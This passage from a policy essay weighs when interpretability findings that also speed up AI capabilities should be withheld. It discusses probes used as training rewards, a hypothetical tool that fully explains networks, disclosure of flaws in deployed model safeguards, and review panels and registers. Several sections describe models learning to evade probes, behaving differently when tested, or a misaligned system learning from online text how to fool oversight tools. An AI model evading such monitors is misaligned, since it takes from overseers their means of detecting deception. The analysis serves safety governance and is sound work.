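Researchers disagree about how easily developers could adopt such methods. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda argued that fitting them into a leading company's training system would be a "massive pain", so companies would do it only for major gains. When challenged in the comments, he conceded that it would be much easier if the company used a probe's score only as a reward, as Goodfire does. A commenter replied that the changes would take a few days at most.

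Nanda also doubted that Goodfire could earn much by selling such methods to the leading laboratories. There are only about five potential customers, and he estimated that any of them could rediscover all the work for at most $25 million. These are the same laboratories that secrecy would be meant to slow down.

Many safety researchers also worry that such methods would spoil interpretability as an independent test for deception. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* states the objection as a general rule that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique "eventually degrades" it.

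Nanda thinks this depends on facts that nobody has established. Training against one probe might leave other tools working. He expects a probe that stays fixed during training to do less damage than one that researchers retrain every 100 steps, because retraining would push the model to keep finding new ways to evade the probe. But he also thinks retraining would probably make the method more effective, so the version most useful to developers may also do the most damage to later audits.

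Authors could divide a paper like Goodfire's by publishing the probes that detect false claims, along with tests of whether the probes still work after training, and holding back the procedure that turns scores into rewards. In Goodfire's experiments, detection and correction without retraining produced about half of the total fall in hallucinations. That may be too little to justify a delay. With the illustrative values used earlier for the delay model, a three-month hold is worthwhile only if the partial release keeps at least about 57% of the safety benefit when others would need 6 months to find the method, or 66% when they would need 2. The required share is higher still if a company that rediscovers the method doesn't disclose it. The fall in hallucinations is also only a crude measure of the safety benefit.

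The test therefore favours full publication unless a particular safety experiment is unfinished. In that case, the authors could withhold the training procedure for up to three months while researchers train new probes on the finished model and check whether these catch what the old ones caught. The hold would end when the experiment does. If the new probes fail, the authors should publish that result at once, even if they withhold the procedure for the rest of the three months. One of Nanda's critics warned that companies will use a valuable method by default unless somebody shows that it hides bad behaviour.

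Nanda would be more open than this, because he expects to learn something useful for safety even from people who use model internals purely to improve capabilities. Critics of Goodfire would be stricter, and some object to any plan to sell such methods to the leading developers. Soares would probably share a powerful successor only within his network.

### A tool that fully explains any network

Nobody is close to building such a tool, and Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. The case is still worth working through because the tool's safety benefit and risk would both be enormous. Safety teams could use it to look for deception in the leading models, but engineers could also use it to find inefficiencies in them.

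The test suggests giving people the tool's answers but not the tool. Commey describes a similar arrangement for AI models, called structured access, in which the developer handles every use. A researcher might ask the tool's owners whether a certain model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The owners would return an answer with enough evidence to check it, but not a full account of the network. Outside teams should also be able to try the tool on small networks they already understand, since a convincing but mistaken explanation could lead people to trust a dangerous model.

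This would be hard to arrange for the models that matter most. Their developers won't hand over the weights, so auditors would have to run the tool inside the companies, near the engineers who could gain most from it. Strictly separating auditors from engineers would reduce the problem, but the auditors would still learn things their colleagues wanted to know.

The first restriction could last six months, and each three-month renewal would require new reasons. It should end once safety teams have examined the leading models and outside researchers have confirmed that the tool's explanations are correct. It should end sooner if another group publishes the tool, or if there is good evidence that a leading developer has secretly built its own, because secrecy would then mostly keep the tool from everyone else. Under Navaie's procedure, outsiders could challenge any restriction that continued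 past its review date.

Even people who usually favour publication are unsure about this case. 1a3orn's argument still points towards release, since 1a3orn values a world in which anyone can look inside a model. Soares would wait until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the tool wisely, but nobody could say when that had happened.

A commenter on *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* gave a different reason to keep powerful tools off the internet. AI systems learn from what people post there, so a misaligned system might learn how the tool works and what its users expect to see. Hobbhahn and Chan mention a similar risk, and doubt that filtering the training data would remove it entirely. The concern seems weaker for a tool that could explain everything than for the partial tools researchers have now, because a model would have to change its internal workings, not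 just its answers, to fool a complete tool.

### A weakness in a deployed model's safeguards

Interpretability researchers may also discover a way around the safeguards of a model already in use. The NSABB's standard fits this case well because the people to worry about want to cause harm but lack a method, the misuse would be direct, and it could begin on the day of publication. Unlike a better training method, such a weakness is also something the model's developer can try to fix.

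The authors should tell the developer about the weakness privately, then publish after the developer repairs it or after three months, whichever comes first. They should also warn other companies whose models might share the weakness. The paper can describe the type of weakness, how often the attack worked and whether the repair held, but leave out the working details. Other safety researchers would still learn what to look for in their own models.

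Commey gives a condition that helps to set the deadline. A private warning achieves its purpose only if defenders finish before attackers find the weakness independently and before the public release. If repairs and independent discoveries each have a constant chance of happening in any month, the probability of success is

*P* = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the number of months before publication, 1/μ is the average time to a repair and 1/λ is the average time before an attacker finds the weakness. Suppose a repair takes 1 month on average and an attacker takes 6 months to find the weakness. Waiting 1 month before publication gives a 59% chance of success, 3 months gives 83% and 6 months gives 86%. A deadline of about three months therefore provides most of the benefit of waiting.

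If attackers would also need only 1 month on average, the chance of success never rises above 50%, however long the authors wait. Halving the average repair time would raise that limit to about 67%. In this case, the authors can help more by giving the developer a clear report and a suggested repair than by extending the deadline.

Models with downloadable weights need different treatment, because the developer can't repair copies that other people already have. Commey's model assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the default safeguards from downloadable AI models anyway, although the safeguards may still deter casual misuse. Before publishing, a finding's authors should warn the companies that host the affected model for many users, so they can add their own filters. A month's delay may be enough, and it should end sooner if the main hosts have acted.

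The three positions differ least on this case. Barez and colleagues, who generally oppose restrictions on interpretability research, also want authors to work with the developer first. Supporters of openness would probably insist on a firm deadline, because without one a developer could leave the weakness unfixed and not tell its users. People who prefer a trusted circle might never release the working details. That would do fairly little harm to safety research as long as independent testers could get the details. Testers would need them because someone other than the developer has to check that the repair works.

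## Who should decide?

The five questions leave a lot to judgment, so the decision depends on who answers them. A good judge would understand the finding, have the authority to act on the answer, decide before someone else publishes the same finding, and have nothing to gain from the decision. The table compares seven candidates.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Authority | Speed | Conflict of interest |
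|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Best on the finding, weaker on what developers could do with it | Full for independent researchers, little for employees | Days | Wants credit for the result |
| Laboratory | Best on what developers could do with it | Strong, through employment contracts | Days to months | Can profit from the finding while rivals lack it |
| Network of peers | Good | Persuasion only | Days or weeks | Members are often friends and share assumptions |
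| Journals and conferences | Uneven | Each controls only what it publishes itself | Months | Want important papers |
| Funders | Good on the plan, weak on the result | Conditions on grants | Months | Want their projects to succeed |
| Independent board | Depends on what laboratories show it | Only what laboratories or the law give it | Weeks, if it already exists | Smallest, though members often come from the field |
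| Government | Weak on the technique, best on security threats | Strong over its own secrets, weak over private research | Months | May favour national advantage over safety |

### Authors and their peers

Authors usually understand their finding best, but they may know little about how large companies train models, and therefore about what those companies would gain from it. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories, quoted by the National Academies, observed that enthusiasm can lead researchers to exaggerate a project's benefits, and that a lack of specific information about threats can lead them to discount its risks. Imperiale and Relman argue that the choice cannot belong to a single person, "and certainly not just the researcher".

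Leaving the choice to each author causes another problem when several teams have the same result, because any one of them can publish it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Wasil and colleagues apply it to companies that deploy AI models. Suppose five teams independently find something that ought to stay private for a few months, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the teams shared their judgments and followed the majority, the chance would fall to about 6%.

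This is a good argument for consulting peers, but it assumes that the teams know about one another's results and make independent mistakes. A network like the one Soares wants would help teams learn about one another's results, but it probably wouldn't make their mistakes more independent. It also couldn't stop a member who disagreed with the majority from publishing.

### Journals, funders and boards

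A journal can refuse a paper but can't stop it from appearing elsewhere. Two journals turned down the horsepox paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it, and an interpretability researcher can publish without one. Conference organisers have more influence over students and academics, who need conference papers for their careers, but their papers are often online before the organisers see them.

Funders can act earlier. A foundation that pays for safety research could ask applicants to agree to a review before the work starts, though neither side would know much about the result at that stage. This would not cover the leading companies, which pay for their own interpretability research.

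An independent board has the least to gain from either publishing or withholding a finding, but it usually lacks the power to decide. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity could only advise, and the review body planned under the 2026 biology policy would also leave the decision to the funding agencies. Unless a law required laboratories to cooperate, a board for AI research would depend on them even to learn that a finding existed.

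### What laboratories publish

Many interpretability researchers work at AI laboratories, and in practice the laboratory decides whether their findings are published. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three groups. "Capabilities" research makes models more efficient or better at tasks in general, and the company said it usually didn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether such methods work, and includes mechanistic interpretability.

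These groups sort research by its purpose, but whether research has a capabilities externality depends on its effects. The account of induction heads counts as alignment science, no matter how much it helped the designers of H3. A method like Goodfire's could arguably go in any of the three groups. The 2023 statement leaves unclear how Anthropic would treat a safety finding that also made training cheaper, although the company has said that it formally reviews difficult cases.

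Google DeepMind's restrictions appear to have had a commercial purpose. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing, and one said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said the company had held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

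Six months is also the longest initial hold that came from applying the five questions to the earlier cases. Outsiders would find it hard to tell an embargo that protects a company's market position from one that gives safety researchers more time.

Many AI companies publish few scientific papers. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study of 317 private AI companies, each worth over $1 billion, led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University. More than half had never played a leading part in a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, only eight of whom had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where companies publish much of their interpretability research, so it makes them look more secretive than they are.

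By 2026 the companies were also negotiating over what outsiders could publish about their models. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But in October, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information people need to judge a model's risk. An interpretability finding that also speeds up capabilities would often be both.

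Employees who disagree with their company's decision may not be free to say so. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over legally binding limits on what they can say. Some contracts restrict criticism of the company for life. Google replied, in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and that new employees now sign different contracts.

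In-house reviewers are in a similar position. Wasil and colleagues warn that a reviewer who opposes a paper the company's leaders want to publish may fear retaliation. A reviewer who wants to publish a paper the leaders would rather keep private could have the same fear. Google is moving its 90-person responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports worries that the team will lose access and independence.

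### Secret outside, in use inside

A company that withholds a finding can still train models with it. Anthropic said in 2023 that its capabilities research, most of it unpublished, "generates and improves on the models" that its safety researchers study. Withholding a finding therefore keeps its benefits from rivals without slowing the company itself. A 20% saving in training compute, like the one reported for Hyena, would put the company a little under four months further ahead of rivals who lack the finding.

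Wasil and colleagues see a possible benefit in this. A company with a longer lead can spend more time on safety, and if fewer companies are close to the front, each may feel less pressure to cut corners. They add that this holds only if the leaders are relatively responsible. A company could also use its lead to build a stronger model sooner, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

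The earlier model of delay can include the company's own use. Let *q* now be the harm from that use, as a share of the harm from full publication. Assuming that anyone who rediscovers the finding publishes it, withholding pays if

expected delay × ((1 − *q*)*h* − (1 − *s*)*b*) > *c*

As before, *h* is the monthly harm from full publication, *b* the monthly safety benefit, *s* the share of that benefit a trusted circle keeps, and *c* the fixed cost of review and secrecy. Let *q* be the share of the harm that occurs even if the finding is withheld. With the same illustrative values (*h* = 3, *b* = 5, *s* = 0.5), withholding does more harm than good once *q* exceeds one sixth, even if *c* is zero. A leading company that used the finding in its main training runs could easily exceed that threshold, while a university group with no large models would have a *q* close to zero. A finding worth withholding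 at a university might therefore be worth publishing at a leading company.

Some of the harm could come before the company releases anything, because a withheld training method would strengthen its internal models first. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, said that laboratories had repeatedly failed to deploy safeguards internally.

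### What the US government can forbid

American courts strongly disfavour prior restraint, which means blocking something before it is published. In 1979 the Department of Energy obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about building a hydrogen bomb, although the information was already public. The court lifted the injunction after the article appeared elsewhere. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* (Kraemer and Gostin, 2012) argues that forcing the H5N1 researchers or journals to withhold their results could have violated the First Amendment. The government's actual request did not violate it, because the journals were free to refuse.

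Officials can't easily get around this by attaching conditions to grants. The National Institutes of Health once required Stanford University to seek approval before publishing preliminary findings on artificial hearts. Stanford sued, and in 1991 a court ruled that federally funded research should be free from prior restraint. But Kraemer and Gostin note that the government doesn't have to fund research. This may help explain why the biology rules now focus on which experiments to fund.

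Classification is a stronger power, but it applies more narrowly. The 1985 directive NSDD-189 makes it the means of controlling federally funded basic research. The National Academies explain that officials can normally classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. The two exceptions are information about nuclear weapons and patent applications whose disclosure might harm national security. Officials therefore couldn't normally classify an interpretability finding that a company made with its own money, unless the company had applied for a patent on it.

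The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers. A company can make its researchers wait six months to publish, but a federal agency usually couldn't impose the same delay on a university. American law therefore leaves most of the power to withhold interpretability findings with the companies that could profit from using them in secret.

### Export rules and private sharing

The Dutch government used export rules to demand a licence for Fouchier's paper, but American rules would seldom allow this. The main US export rules for technology with both civil and military uses do not cover published research, however sensitive it is. They also let authors send drafts to co-authors, other researchers and conference organisers. The rules for military technology are stricter. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that posting information online without government approval does not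 by itself exempt the information from those rules.

These exemptions favour open publication over sharing within a trusted circle. The National Academies warn that researchers who voluntarily accept limits on communicating a basic result may bring it under export controls that would not otherwise apply. The controls can also cover sharing information with foreign colleagues inside the United States. If an interpretability finding concerned a controlled technology, its author might be free to post it publicly but need a licence to send it privately to a safety team in London.

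Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the National Academies, thought stricter controls might encourage researchers to avoid security reviews and rely on the exemption for public information.

China's proposed controls cover 23 AI technologies but similarly exempt any that are already public through papers or open-source releases, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). A Chinese team could apparently share a published method with anyone, but might need a licence to show an unpublished one to chosen researchers abroad.

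### Competitors who agree to hold back

Antitrust law forbids many agreements that reduce competition, and rivals who jointly promised not to publish or use a better training method could be accused of making one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers would still have to prove this, but the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about private agreements. Outsiders may also doubt the companies' motives. Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, asked whether safety was the leaders' only reason for wanting to slow down.

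Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such an exemption in *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Cybersecurity provides a precedent for legal protection. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2015 US law that gave companies immunity for sharing information about threats and software flaws, though it did not fully remove their fear of liability. Sharing a warning about a weakness in a model's safeguards would be quite similar. Agreeing to withhold a cheaper way to train models is harder to defend, because customers could end up with worse or more expensive products. For that kind of finding, it is probably safer for outsiders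 to advise each company separately than for rivals to decide together.

### A review panel with outside members

Authors would answer the five questions themselves, publish most findings immediately, and send such a panel only the few that looked risky. The panel could include safety researchers from several laboratories, independent scientists and security experts. Imperiale and Relman would also include members of the public in a similar group for biology.

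Wasil and colleagues proposed a board inside each company, with at least one member from each of the safety, governance and security teams, and suggested that an outside organisation might run it later. They gave two weeks as an example deadline. At 2022 publication rates, they expected a board to fully review only 3 to 10 decisions.

A two-week review would be fast enough to be useful. If other people would take an average of two months to find the same result, there is about a 20% chance that someone else will find it during a two-week review, compared with 78% during a three-month one. The panel would only advise, since the company owns the research. A company that rejected the advice would have to explain its decision when the finding eventually came out.

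Companies would have good reason to object that the panel might show a valuable method to people who work for their competitors. They already fear that outside evaluators will take secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and preventing anyone from evaluating two laboratories at once.

The panel could deal with this by having members from the laboratories help write its standards and study closed cases, while only independent members read new submissions. The independent members would know less about how companies train models, so they would have to ask the submitting company's engineers some questions. But competitors would not see the finding or vote on it, which should also reduce the antitrust risk.

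### A register with expiry dates

Even a good decision to withhold a finding can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers write up a risky result, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository with a short explanation of why they held it back. The researchers would publish it when another team released something similar, and could also choose to publish after a set time. The timestamp would help them claim credit. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in the seventeenth century for the same purpose.

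A shared register could apply this to many laboratories and make the expiry dates binding. Each entry would expire within six months unless the laboratory gave new reasons for renewing it. The host would regularly publish the number of entries and their ages, but not their subjects, which would tell people what to look for.

A federal agency would be a poor host. Kraemer and Gostin explain that the public can request records held by agencies, and that marking unclassified information as sensitive does not automatically exempt it. Imperiale and Relman write that scientists and foreign partners may distrust a government that controls such information. An independent non-profit would avoid these records requests and might reduce the distrust.

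The register could also show when one company has silently rediscovered another's finding. If two companies deposited the same finding three months apart, the host would know that both had it despite the secrecy, and could ask them to release it early. After a few years, such matches would provide some of the first real evidence of how long rediscovery takes in interpretability. Somebody would have to judge whether two findings were similar enough to count as a match, which Wasil and colleagues admit is partly subjective.

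The main danger is theft, because the register would collect many of the field's most valuable secrets in one place. The host could limit the damage by leaving each full document with the company and storing only a one-page description and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the document. Thieves would then get hints instead of complete methods, and the host could later use the code to check that the company had not altered the document. However, a company could refuse to hand over the document when the entry expired. The host could still publish the description and name the company that had broken its promise.

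### A rule about internal use

A company could follow the panel's advice, register its finding and still use it to train a stronger model. To prevent this, companies could agree to state whether they are withholding each finding for safety or for commercial reasons. If the reason was safety, the company could test the finding on small models but not use it in a large training run. If it did, it would have to give the full result to approved outside safety researchers within two weeks, because they would need it to study the new model. Everyone else would still have to wait until the expiry date. A company that wanted to use the finding freely could call it a trade secret, but it could not then claim to be withholding it for safety.

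This rule would be hard to enforce because engineers may forget where an idea came from, which is also the problem with Soares's promise not to use shared ideas. But a company, unlike a network of friends, keeps code and records for its large training runs, and evaluators working inside the company could search them for a particular method. They might miss a rewritten method, but they would have a good chance of catching the deliberate use of a whole method in a major run. They would also need the right to publish what they found, a right that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed in public and, according to Reuters, sought to limit in private.
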